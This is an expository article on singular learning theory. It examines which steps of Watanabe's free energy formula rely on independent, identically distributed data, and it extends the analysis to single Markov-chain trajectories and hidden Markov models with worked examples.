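# Singular learning theory when the training data are not independent and identically distributed

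## The free energy formula and where it assumes independent, identically distributed data

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies how well Bayesian learners predict when many parameter settings of a model give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models. Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry. Its best-known result is a formula for the free energy, a measure of how badly a model and its prior fit n samples taken together. The formula is for samples that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they all come from the same distribution and none depends on the others.

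Much of the data in machine learning is not independent and identically distributed. A word in a text depends on the words before it. Engineers change the mix of data sources while a language model trains. A reinforcement learner, which learns from the results of its own actions, generates data that shift as it learns. How much of the formula still holds in such cases depends on which consequences of independence each step of its proof uses.

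### Likelihood, posterior and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a d-dimensional space. For a neural network, w is the list of all its weights. The likelihood of w is the probability that the model assigns to the data when its parameter is w. If the model treats the samples X_1, ..., X_n as independent draws from p(x|w), the likelihood is the product p(X_1|w) × ... × p(X_n|w). A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters fixed before seeing any data. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to integrate to one, which gives the posterior.

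Write L_n(w) for the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the n samples, and L(w) for its expected value under the true distribution q. Let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest possible L. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is then never negative, and it equals zero exactly on the set of best parameters. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, statisticians call the case realisable. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw.

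The integral is the likelihood averaged over the prior. By the chain rule of probability, F_n also equals the total log loss of a Bayesian who predicts X_1, then X_2 having seen X_1, and so on. A low free energy therefore means good predictions over the whole sequence, which is why statisticians use it to compare models.

A case is regular if there is one best parameter and K curves upward from it in every direction, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular because, for example, when a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The zero set of K can then be a curve or a surface, possibly one that crosses itself, and K may rise from it at different rates in different directions, as *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out.

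### The formula, and what λ and m measure

In Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, the formula reads

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1),

where O_P(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The first term is the loss that even the best parameter would suffer. The rest is the price of not knowing that parameter in advance. The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m come from a volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with excess loss below ε. As ε goes to zero,

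V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. In a regular case V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the older Bayesian information criterion. Singularities push λ below d/2, provided that the prior is positive there.

A rough argument that ignores the randomness and replaces L_n by L shows why a volume should govern the integral. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is far above it, so its integral is about V(1/n). The negative logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a constant.

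The smallest interesting example has two parameters, a and b. Suppose that the model gives each observation a normal distribution with mean ab and variance 1/2, and that the true mean is zero. Then K(a,b) = a²b². The best parameters fill both axes, which cross at the origin. Take a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. By symmetry one quadrant is enough, and the condition a²b² < ε becomes ab < t with t = √ε. For a below t every b qualifies, which contributes an area of t. For a above t, b must lie below t/a, and the integral of t/a from t to 1 is t log(1/t). In total

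V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = d/2 = 1. At ε = 0.0001, this volume is 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the regular K = a² + b². With a million samples, the terms beyond n L_n(w₀), excluding the bounded ones, total about 4.3 in the singular case (6.9 from the λ term minus 2.6 from the multiplicity term) and 13.8 in the regular case.

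Simulations with independent draws support the coefficient λ. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe (2022) fitted products of an 8 × 6 and a 6 × 8 matrix to 200 noisy samples of a matrix whose true rank was 2. For that model λ is 24, while half the number of free dimensions is 30. The theory predicts an expected excess loss on a new sample of about λ/n, which is 0.12 here. The average over 200 trials was 0.117, closer to that prediction than to the 0.15 that half the dimension would give.

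λ is usually impossible to compute for a neural network, and a trained network sits at a single point of the parameter space. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore consider the same volume restricted to a small ball around a local minimum v, where it covers the parameters whose loss exceeds L(v) by less than ε. The exponent of this volume is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at v. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best parameters. To estimate the LLC, they sample parameters near v from a flattened posterior, in which the log-likelihood has a weight of β = 1/log n and a Gaussian term keeps the samples close to v. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average L_n of the samples and L_n(v). The claim that the Gaussian term leaves the coefficient equal to the LLC is a conjecture, but it fits their experiments.

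Local coefficients matter because they help determine which region of parameter space the posterior favours. Watanabe (2024) shows in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* that the total free energy is, to leading order, the smallest value of n L + λ log n among the regions, where L is a region's lowest loss and λ is its local coefficient. If one region has λ = 5 and another has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.01, the posterior favours the simpler region until n reaches about 14,000 and then moves to the more accurate one. These theorems concern Bayesian posteriors. Applying them to networks trained by gradient descent requires a further assumption, which Lau and colleagues suspect is correct but do not consider rigorously established.

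### Where the proof uses independence

Lists of the theory's conditions rarely include independence, so a reader who checks only those lists can easily miss the largest condition. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) assumes i.i.d. draws in its set-up, then lists analyticity and some mild integrability and regularity conditions as the requirements for the asymptotics. Lau and colleagues do much the same.

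It enters in the first line. The proof takes the loss of the best parameter out of the integral:

F_n = n L_n(w₀) − log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n K_n(w)) dw, with K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀).

This requires the log-likelihood to be a sum with one term per sample, which a product likelihood gives. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) still writes the free energy with that product, and Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, marks the corresponding step of Bayes' rule with "i.i.d." above the equals sign. Strictly, the product form is a choice about the model rather than a fact about the data. For ordered data, the chain rule also gives a sum, with terms −log p(X_i | X_1, ..., X_(i−1), w). But each term depends on the whole past, so L_n is no longer an average of one fixed function over separate samples.

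Next, L_n(w) has to converge to one fixed function L(w). For i.i.d. data, this follows from the law of large numbers. Identical distribution gives every sample the same expected loss, and independence makes the fluctuations around that loss cancel. Weaker conditions than independence can also be enough. For a stationary and ergodic process (one whose statistics do not change over time and whose long-run averages are the same on every run), the ergodic theorem gives the same limit. There is no such easy replacement if the distribution changes from sample to sample, because L_n then follows a running average of different expected losses, which may never converge. Since λ is a property of K, and K comes from L, without a fixed L there may be no single λ to put in the formula.

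The geometric part of the proof holds for any analytic K, whatever process produced the data. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees a change of variables w = g(u) after which K is locally a product of even powers, u_1^(2k_1) × ... × u_d^(2k_d). The prior, multiplied by the stretching factor of the change of variables, becomes a positive function times |u_1^(h_1) × ... × u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all local patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value in one patch. The function a²b² already has the right form, with both k's equal to 1 and both h's equal to 0, so each coordinate gives 1/2 and m is 2. For the regular function a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with stretching factor |u|, and the coordinate u gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the expected value d/2.

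The hard step is the noise. The integral contains K_n and not K, and near the best parameters both K and the random error in K_n go to zero, so it is unclear at first which of them wins. In the new variables Watanabe shows that

K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − n^(−1/2) u^k ξ_n(u),

where u^(2k) is short for the product of even powers and u^k for its root. Here ξ_n(u) is a sum of n random terms with mean zero, divided by √n. For i.i.d. data the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal at each single u. The proof needs more than that: the whole random function ξ_n must converge to a Gaussian process uniformly over u, so that even its largest value stays under control. Independence also fixes the covariance of the limit, which involves only one sample at a time because the cross terms between different samples vanish. Once the convergence holds, the rest is short. With t = nK, the exponent becomes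 −t + √t ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears except through ξ_n. The noise can change the bounded term of the formula but cannot touch λ or m.

In the example with mean ab, K_n equals a²b² − 2ab X̄, where X̄ is the average observation, so ξ_n is 2√n X̄, a normal variable with variance 2. If the observations keep the same individual distribution but come from a Gaussian sequence in which observations j steps apart have correlation 0.9^j, K does not change, so neither do λ and m. The variance of ξ_n rises towards 38, which alters only the bounded term. If instead all n observations are copies of the first, X̄ does not approach zero, ξ_n grows like √n, and the expansion fails. In this example, then, dependence leaves the logarithmic terms unchanged as long as it fades fast enough.

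This step also requires a condition unrelated to independence. The log-likelihood ratio f(x,w) = log(p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)) must have relatively finite variance, meaning that the expected value of f² is at most a constant times K(w). Realisable cases and regular cases satisfy this condition. A singular model that cannot reproduce q may violate it, and the free energy can then behave differently even for independent samples. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. If the formula fails on a language model, dependence in the data may therefore not be the cause.

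Results on prediction error also require all samples to be interchangeable. For i.i.d. data, the expected loss on a new sample equals the expected value of F_(n+1) − F_n, because the next training sample has the same distribution as a test sample and is independent of the first n. The difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n, which gives the figure of 0.12 in the matrix experiment. Watanabe proves the λ/n result by a separate argument, since one cannot in general subtract two asymptotic formulas term by term. In a time series, the next observation continues the history the learner has already seen, so predicting it is a different task from predicting a fresh series. Leave-one-out cross-validation and the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), two standard estimates of prediction error, have the same problem.

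### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

One reason to start from i.i.d. data is convenience. In his paper on unknown information sources, Watanabe gives a more principled reason, which begins with the modeller rather than the data.

A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability. The usual example is tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The tosses are not independent, since a run of heads is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but their joint probability depends only on the number of heads. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a distribution q at random from some distribution Q over distributions, and then drew every sample independently from q.

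Suppose a modeller chooses a prior and a product likelihood. The probability they assign to a data set is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which does not depend on the order of the samples. The modeller has therefore treated the data as exchangeable, so by de Finetti's theorem some q and Q exist. The chosen model and prior are one candidate for the true q and Q, which remain unknown. Watanabe concludes that it would be a contradiction to accept the model but reject the existence of q and Q. On this view, the i.i.d. assumption adds nothing to what the modeller has already assumed.

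This works as an argument about consistency, but it applies only to someone who means the product likelihood as a claim about the data. Someone who knows that the order of the samples matters, and uses the product because it is easy to compute, has not accepted exchangeability and can reject the conclusion. Watanabe acknowledges part of this. He writes that the mathematics is the same whether or not q exists in the real world, and that an evaluation has an objective meaning only if there are scientific grounds to assume that q exists. In the same paper, he writes that methods for evaluating models and priors are "not yet fully constructed" for general dependent cases such as time series.

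Text fails the test because shuffling the words of a sentence makes it far less probable. A model that predicts the next word from the previous ones also does not have a product likelihood over single words. Treating whole blocks of text as the samples helps only if the blocks arrive in no particular order. Data whose source changes during training fails the test too. If a training run begins with web pages and ends with mathematics, swapping an early document with a late one produces a sequence that the run would hardly ever generate, so no single q, however complicated, can produce that run by independent draws.

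### Dependence, changing distributions and feedback

Real training data depart from the assumption in three ways, and each damages the proof in a different place.

If the data are dependent but their statistics don't change over time, there is still a single function L, the long-run average loss per step, so λ and m keep their definitions. We must prove again that ξ_n converges, now with cross terms in its covariance, and show that the dependence fades quickly enough for the noise to stay bounded.

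Even when the samples are independent, a change in their distribution can do more harm, because there is no longer a fixed L. Suppose the first half of the samples come from a distribution q_1 and the second half from q_2. Each distribution has its own expected loss and its own set of best parameters. Halfway through the run, the relevant coefficient is the λ of q_1. The product likelihood weights all samples equally, so after the full run the posterior depends on the average of the two losses, whose λ is in general different from those of both q_1 and q_2.

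Feedback arises when the data depend on the learner. A reinforcement learner's current parameters determine its actions, the actions determine what it observes, and the observations change the parameters. The distribution of sample i is therefore random, since it depends on the first i − 1 steps, and two runs of the same learner can have different data and different losses to minimise. We cannot write down L before the run begins, because it depends partly on the path the learner will take.

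## One long Markov chain as the training sample

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the distribution of each state depends only on the state before it. It is the simplest kind of dependent data whose statistics do not change over time. Suppose the chain has finitely many states and can get from any state to any other, and the learner sees a single run of n steps rather than n independent samples. If the model contains the true chain, the free energy formula still holds in its original form. A short literature search found no published theorem that gives the full singular formula for one dependent trajectory, so the argument below is a derivation, though each step is standard.

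### Relative entropy rate as excess loss

The true probability of moving from state i to state j is q(j|i), and the model's probability is p(j|i,w). The model's likelihood for a run X_0, X_1, ..., X_n, given its starting state, is the product of the terms p(X_t|X_(t−1),w). The log loss is again a sum with one term per step, and each term depends only on two consecutive states.

Let π(i) be the fraction of time that the chain spends in state i in the long run. By the ergodic theorem, the average loss L_n(w) converges to

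L(w) = Σ_i π(i) Σ_j q(j|i) (−log p(j|i,w)).

In the realisable case the lowest possible loss is that of q itself, and the excess loss is

K(w) = Σ_i π(i) D_i(w), with D_i(w) = Σ_j q(j|i) log( q(j|i) / p(j|i,w) ).

D_i is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true and the modelled distribution of the next state when the chain is in state i. K is the relative entropy rate, the average extra loss per step from using the model's transition probabilities instead of the true ones. If the model's transition probabilities are positive analytic functions of w, then K is analytic too, and Hironaka's theorem gives it a λ and an m as before.

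Because every D_i is non-negative, K is at least the smallest π(i) times the sum of the D_i, and at most the largest π(i) times that sum. A constant factor in K does not change how fast V(ε) shrinks, so in the realisable case λ and m depend on which states the chain visits but not on how often it visits them.

### An upper bound from Jensen's inequality

Suppose first that the starting state is drawn from π. The chain then has distribution π at every step, so the expected value of K_n(w) is exactly K(w) for every n. This does not require independence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

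The integral part of the free energy, −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nK_n(w)) dw, is a concave function of K_n. Jensen's inequality states that the expected value of a concave function is at most the function's value at the expected input. Hence

E[F_n] ≤ n L(w₀) − log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw.

The right-hand side is deterministic and equals n L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. Dependence between the steps cannot raise the expected free energy above this value. If a realisable chain starts in some other state, the bound rises by at most a constant, because the average fraction of time spent in each state differs from π by order 1/n.

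Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, use the same inequality for realisable sources that may be dependent and may change over time. They replace nK(w) with the relative entropy between the true and modelled distributions of the whole sequence of n observations. Expanding this to second order around the true parameter, they obtain a penalty of at most (d/2) log n plus terms that stay bounded when the Fisher information does. For a chain with N states and unrestricted transition probabilities, d is N(N − 1). The stationary probabilities π(i) affect only the bounded term, through the determinant of the Fisher information matrix.

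They also treat the case in which all derivatives below some even order k vanish at the true parameter, where the bound is (d/k) log n. For K = a²b² at the origin, k is 4 and d is 2, so the bound is ½ log n. The coefficient ½ is the correct λ, but the bound omits the reduction of log log n that comes from m = 2, because the argument replaces K by a multiple of a⁴ + b⁴, which has a smaller volume of good parameters. Keeping K itself in the integral gives both terms.

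Jensen's inequality alone does not guarantee a logarithmic penalty if the source can change. Lattimore and Hutter construct a model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1, which predicts a 1 at step n with probability θ + a_n(θ − ½)², capped at one. The true parameter is θ = ½, a fair coin, and the Fisher information there is the same at every step. But if the numbers a_n grow fast enough, the interval of parameters that still predict well shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the penalty can grow arbitrarily faster than ½ log n. This cannot happen for a chain with fixed transition probabilities, because the function in the exponent is n times a fixed function K.

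### Why the noise does not change λ

The upper bound concerns an average over runs. To get the formula for F_n itself, one has to show that K_n stays close enough to K on nearly every run.

Let N_i be the number of steps that the run takes from state i, N_ij the number of those that go to j, and f_ij(w) = log( q(j|i) / p(j|i,w) ). In the realisable case the log-likelihood ratio splits into two sums:

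n K_n(w) = Σ_i N_i D_i(w) + Σ_ij ( N_ij − N_i q(j|i) ) f_ij(w).

The first sum adds up, over the run, the average loss in each state visited. Since K is a weighted sum of non-negative terms, D_i(w) is at most K(w)/π(i), so a parameter that is nearly optimal overall cannot predict badly from a state that the chain visits regularly. For the same reason, the first sum equals nK(w) times a factor between the smallest and the largest of the ratios N_i/(nπ(i)). These ratios all converge to one by the ergodic theorem.

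The second sum consists of martingale differences, which are random terms with mean zero given everything that came before. Such terms are uncorrelated even when they are dependent, so the variance of N_ij − N_i q(j|i) is at most n/4, however slowly the chain mixes. If the model's probabilities for the moves the chain makes are bounded away from zero, then f_ij(w)² is also at most a constant times K(w), because D_i behaves like a weighted sum of these squares. The second sum therefore has absolute value at most M √(nK(w)), where M is random but bounded in probability and does not depend on w.

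The rest is an inequality. M √(nK) is never more than nK/4 + M². Once every visit ratio lies between ½ and 2,

nK(w)/4 − M² ≤ nK_n(w) ≤ 3nK(w) + M².

Substituting either bound into the integral gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term, since multiplying K by ¼ or by 3 changes neither λ nor m. The free energy lies between the two results, which proves the formula. With finitely many states, the noise depends on a finite table of counts, so the proof can use bounded variances instead of convergence to a Gaussian process.

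The chain's mixing time, roughly how long it takes to become nearly independent of its past, affects this argument only by determining how long the run must be before the visit ratios come close to one. The chain does not have to mix. A chain that alternates strictly between two groups of states never becomes independent of the group it started in, but its visit ratios still converge and the formula holds.

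Slow mixing can still make n L_n(w₀), the loss of the best parameter, vary a good deal from run to run. If two models both contain the true chain, this term is the same for both and cancels when they are compared.

### A coin with an unnecessary memory

Suppose the data come from tossing a fair coin, but the model lets each toss depend on the previous one. The probability of a 1 is ½ + ab after a 0 and ½ after a 1. The prior is uniform on the square where a and b run from −½ to ½.

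The chain spends half its time in state 0, where the divergence is −½ log(1 − 4a²b²), or about 2a²b² for small ab. The divergence in state 1 is zero, so K is about a²b². The matching example with a normal distribution has the same function, so λ = ½, m = 2 and the logarithmic terms at a million tosses again come to about 4.3. The regular formula gives 13.8, which would be right if a and b were separate deviations, with probabilities ½ + a after a 0 and ½ + b after a 1.

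Evaluating the integral in the Jensen bound directly gives 3.8, so the bounded part of that integral is about −0.5. The best parameter's loss is exactly n log 2. The learner's expected total loss over a million tosses is therefore at most 3.8 nats more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair.

The data in this example are independent, and only the model allows a toss to depend on the previous one. The data mix slowly if we instead suppose that the process moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it changes rooms with probability 1/10,000 and then tosses a fair coin. The model is correct except that it sets the probability of a 1 after a 0 in room B to ½ + ab. The run starts in room A, and the learner can see the room. K is now about a²b²/2, and λ and m are unchanged.

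After 1,000 steps, about 90% of runs have never left room A, and these have no penalty because their data do not depend on a or b. After a million steps, a typical run has changed rooms about 100 times. The share of time spent in room B is then ½ with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which changes the penalty by only about 0.05. A common rule of thumb divides n by the mixing time, here roughly 5,000, to get an effective sample size. For a million steps this gives 200 samples, and the logarithmic terms come to 1.0 instead of 4.3. In a realisable case, the rule greatly underestimates how much the learner can find out.

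### Models that cannot reproduce the chain

If no parameter reproduces q, we measure the excess loss against the best parameter w₀, and f_ij becomes log( p(j|i,w₀) / p(j|i,w) ). Its average in a given state can be negative, because a parameter may predict better than w₀ from some states and worse from others. Only the average over π has to be non-negative, so the bound D_i ≤ K/π(i), which the argument above used, no longer holds.

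A chain of zeros and ones repeats its last value with probability 0.95, and a model treats the values as independent, each being 1 with probability ½ + θ. The best θ is zero, and K is about 2θ² near it. Moving from zero to a small θ changes the expected loss on the next value by about −1.8θ after a 1 and +1.8θ after a 0. Near the optimum these changes are much larger in size than K, and they cancel only to the extent that the run has visited the two states equally often. How well they cancel depends on the long-run variance, which is the variance of one step plus its covariances with all the other steps. For this chain it is 19 times the variance of a single step.

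λ is still ½. The noise lowers the free energy by a random amount that stays bounded in probability, but its mean is about 9.5, compared with 0.5 for independent tosses. At a million steps λ log n is only 6.9. The coefficient is correct, yet the "bounded" term is larger than the term that the coefficient multiplies.

For a finite chain, it is enough that f_ij(w)² is at most a constant times K(w) for every move the chain makes. This is the relatively finite variance condition applied to pairs of neighbouring states, and the realisable case satisfies it automatically. The proof then works with the long-run variance inside M. With infinitely many states, this one-step condition is not enough. The long-run variance itself must be at most a constant times K(w), and the noise must also be controlled uniformly over w.

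When the condition fails, dependence makes the free energy fluctuate even more. Suppose the model contains only two coins, with probabilities ¼ and ¾ for a 1, while the true process produces 0 and 1 equally often, so both coins have the same L. Their total log losses differ by log 3 times the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros. After a million tosses, this has a standard deviation of about 1,100 for independent data and about 4,800 for the chain that repeats itself. The free energy is close to the total log loss of whichever coin happened to fit better, so it can differ from the loss of a fixed w₀ by thousands, and no multiple of log n describes that difference.

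### Unvisited states and runs that get stuck

In the coin example, all information about ab comes from tosses that follow a 0. If the truth and the model are changed so that a 1 is always followed by another 1, and the run starts at 1, then π(0) = 0 and K is zero for every a and b. The volume V(ε) is one for every ε, λ is zero, and the posterior stays equal to the prior. If the run starts at 0 instead, it reaches 1 after a few tosses and stays there. Those tosses change the free energy by a bounded amount, and continuing the run after it reaches 1 does not improve the learner's predictions for tosses that follow a 0.

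A low λ can mean that the data contain no information about part of the model. A rarely visited state i has the same effect as an unvisited one until n is large compared with 1/π(i).

The formula changes more if the process is not ergodic. Suppose the two rooms have no door between them and the process starts in one of them at random. In room A the model gives ½ + ab after a 0 and ½ after a 1. In room B it gives ½ + a after a 0 and ½ + b after a 1. All true probabilities are ½. Half the runs are then in room A and have λ = ½ and m = 2, with a penalty of 4.3 at a million steps. The other half are in room B and have λ = 1, with a penalty of 13.8.

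The average penalty is about 9, which does not match the penalty in any single run. The Jensen bound still holds, because it requires only that the process is stationary. But it is no longer sharp, because it uses the average of the two excess losses. That average has λ = 1, which gives a bound of 13.8.

This example is typical of stationary processes. Cosma Shalizi's annotated bibliography, *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009), attributes to von Neumann the result that every stationary sequence is a mixture of ergodic ones, and notes the parallel with de Finetti's theorem. Each run stays in one ergodic component, the only one the learner sees, so the sensible λ is the one for that component.

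A process can be ergodic even if it cannot reach some states. Sandrić and Šebek (2021), in *Learning from Non-Irreducible Markov Chains*, study chains on infinite spaces that can never reach large parts of the space. One of their examples moves from x to x/2 or to x/2 + ½, each with probability ½. If it starts at a rational number, it never reaches an irrational one. Yet its distribution approaches the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, when the distance between distributions is measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other. They prove that a learner who nearly minimises the average loss over one run also comes close to the lowest long-run loss, provided that the loss varies smoothly with the state. The required sample size is of the same order as in earlier results for chains that can reach the whole space. Learning from such a chain depends on whether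 long-run averages of the loss converge, and how fast.

### What others have proved for one trajectory

Results on Bayesian learning from a single dependent run mostly concern the term of order n. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, assumes the asymptotic equipartition property, by which the log-likelihood per step converges, and a bound on how much prior weight falls on badly behaved hypotheses. He proves that the posterior then converges, even when every model is wrong, and derives a large deviations principle for it, which describes how fast the probability of bad hypotheses decays. McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel study Gibbs posteriors, which replace the log-likelihood with a general loss, for models of dynamical systems observed along an ergodic trajectory. They show that the posterior concentrates on the solutions of a limiting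 optimisation problem. Both lines of work allow much more general processes than a finite chain. They identify the parameters on which the posterior concentrates, but they do not determine λ, which depends on the volume of nearly optimal parameters around these at a scale of 1/n, finer than the results resolve.

For regular Markov models, the logarithmic term is well understood and is the basis of a method for choosing a chain's order, the number of past states on which the next state depends. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ½|A|^k(|A| − 1) log n to the loss of a chain of order k on an alphabet of size |A|. With two symbols and order one, the penalty is log n, which is the 13.8 in the coin example. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, prove that minimising the penalised loss gives the correct order for all large enough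 n, with probability one. Earlier proofs required an upper limit on the order.

They also prove that the Bayesian estimator, which BIC is meant to approximate, fails when the truth is a fair coin. A model with a memory of 50 tosses has about 10^15 possible contexts, so almost certainly none occurs twice in a million tosses. Each prediction is then the first in its context, and a prior that treats both symbols alike makes it exactly ½. The model's free energy is therefore n log 2 with no penalty, whereas the correct model without memory, which must learn the coin's bias, has a penalty of about ½ log n, or 7. BIC rejects the large model because it penalises all its parameters. The free energy formula has a term that is bounded for each fixed model, but not necessarily across an unlimited list of models. Comparing chains by free energy is safe only if the list is finite or the prior penalises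 long memories heavily enough.

The closest published parallel to the martingale argument is Ziemann and Tu's *Learning with little mixing* (2022), which studies regression. The observations are Y_t = f(X_t) + W_t, where the inputs X_t are dependent and the noise W_t is a martingale difference. The learner picks the function with the smallest squared error from a class that contains f. The main term of the bound on the expected excess error depends on the class and the noise. The dependence between inputs enters only through another term, which for well-behaved classes decays exponentially in the length of the run. After a burn-in, the bound is of the same order as for independent data.

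Ziemann and Tu's key condition, hypercontractivity, requires the average fourth power of a function's size along the trajectory to be small whenever its average square is small. In the strongest version, the average fourth power is at most a constant C times the square of the average square. For a process on finitely many states, each with probability at least μ at every step, every class of functions satisfies this with C = 1/μ. As with the bound D_i ≤ K/π(i), the reason is that a function cannot be small on average and large on a state that the process visits regularly. The burn-in can still be long. For a stable linear system whose memory decays like ρ^t, the length they prove sufficient grows roughly like (1 − ρ)^(−4) as ρ approaches one.

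The theorem is an upper bound for one estimator. It measures the size of a class by the number of functions needed to cover it, and does not involve λ. It supports the claim that realisability makes mixing unimportant. Ziemann and Tu report that Nagaraj and colleagues proved matching results for linear regression. If the model is correct, the mixing time affects only the burn-in, but if it is not, in some cases the effective sample size falls by a factor of the mixing time for every method. The factor of 19 in the misspecified example has the same cause.

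Other bounds still depend on the mixing time when n is large. *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* (Truong, 2022) bounds the classification error of neural networks trained on a Markov chain. For a chain that starts from its stationary distribution, one term is √(2/(nγ)), where γ is the spectral gap, a measure of how fast the chain mixes. In the example of the two rooms with a door, γ is 0.0002, so at a million steps this term is 0.1, compared with 0.0014 for independent data. This is consistent with the free energy result because Truong's bound has to hold for all networks at once, including bad ones, whose average loss fluctuates more when the chain mixes slowly. The logarithmic terms of the free energy depend only on parameters close to the optimum, where in the realisable case the fluctuations shrink along with K.

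For singular models, recent statements of the free energy theorem, such as the one in *Math for AI safety* (2026), still assume independent samples. So does *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010), despite its title. Naito and Yamazaki's *Asymptotic Marginal Likelihood on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2014) comes closest to a result for one long chain. It derives the asymptotic form of the marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the free energy, for linear time-series models with singularities. The abstract does not specify whether the asymptotics are for one lengthening series or for many independent ones. The models also have hidden states, so the next observation can depend on the entire past, and the short argument for a visible chain no longer applies because it relied on a finite table of counts.

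## Hidden Markov models and other sequence models with unobserved states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) consists of an unobserved Markov chain and, at each step, an output whose distribution depends only on the current hidden state. In speech recognition, for example, the outputs are features of the sound and the hidden states represent the underlying units of speech. The likelihood of an output sequence is a sum over all the hidden paths that could have produced it, so the learner cannot reduce the data to a table of transition counts, as it could if the chain were observed.

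A data set for an HMM can grow in two ways. One is to add more sequences of the same fixed length T, giving n separate sequences, such as n recorded words. Each sequence then counts as one sample, the samples are i.i.d., and the free energy formula applies unchanged, however strongly the outputs within a sequence depend on each other. The other is to extend a single sequence, and the formula then needs a new proof. Theorems on HMMs exist for both kinds of data, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a theorem for one kind to the other.

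### Redundant hidden states

Suppose the true process has k₀ hidden states and the model has k > k₀. If each state has r free output parameters, the model has d = k(k − 1 + r) parameters. The model can reproduce the truth by merging states, so that several share one output distribution and only the total probability of moving into the group matters. It can also give the extra states zero probability of being entered, in which case their output distributions and the transition probabilities out of them can be anything. Both options give a continuum of best parameters, so the model is singular.

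Counting parameters for the empty-state option gives an upper bound on λ. With a uniform prior, output probabilities bounded away from zero, and sequences of fixed length, the excess loss stays below ε if the k₀(k − 1 + r) parameters of the states in use lie within about √ε of their correct values. The other states' parameters can vary over a wide range. Hence λ is at most k₀(k − 1 + r)/2, which is 12 for a ten-state model with four output symbols and a two-state truth. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 1999) proves the general bound λ ≤ d/2 for singular models, which gives only 60 for the same model.

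### Fitting two hidden states to a fair coin

Let the hidden state and the output each be +1 or −1. The hidden state starts at either value with equal probability and stays the same at each step with probability ½ + a. The output is +1 with probability ½ + b when the hidden state is +1, and with probability ½ − b when it is −1. The prior is uniform on the square where a and b run from −¼ to ¼. The data are tosses of a fair coin, and the model matches their distribution whenever a = 0 or b = 0.

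If every sequence has length one, the output is +1 with probability ½ for every a and b. So the excess loss is zero everywhere, λ is zero, and the posterior equals the prior no matter how many sequences are observed.

With sequences of length two, the learner can see correlation. The product of two neighbouring hidden states is 2a on average, and each output has mean 2b or −2b depending on its state, so neighbouring outputs have correlation 2a × (2b)² = 8ab². Two equal outputs in a row have probability (1 + 8ab²)/2, and

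K(a,b) = −½ log(1 − 64a²b⁴) ≈ 32a²b⁴.

The coordinate a gives the exponent 1/2 and b gives 1/4. λ is the smaller of the two, so λ = 1/4 with multiplicity m = 1, whereas d/2 = 1. At a million pairs, λ log n is 3.5, a quarter of the regular penalty. λ is so small because K grows only as the fourth power of b near b = 0, so values of b up to about n^(−1/4), or 0.03 here, fit nearly as well as b = 0.

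For every fixed sequence length of two or more, λ is 1/4. Outputs j steps apart have correlation 4b²(2a)^j, and the dependence among larger groups of outputs also contains the factor ab², so K is at most a constant times a²b⁴. K is also at least as large as it is for the first two outputs alone.

That depends on the true process being a fair coin. If it is instead an HMM with a = b = 0.2, the distribution of output pairs depends only on ab², so every point on the curve with the same ab² fits equally well, and λ = 1/2. Using triples adds the correlation at distance two, 16a²b². The two correlations determine a and the size of b, and λ rises to 1. A coefficient computed for short sequences may therefore be wrong for longer ones.

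The assumed starting state also affects λ. Suppose again that the coin is fair, but the modeller assumes every sequence starts in hidden state +1. The first output then has mean 2b under the model, so each new sequence gives direct information about b. K behaves like b², and λ is 1/2 instead of 1/4. One long sequence has only one start, so it provides this extra information once instead of n times.

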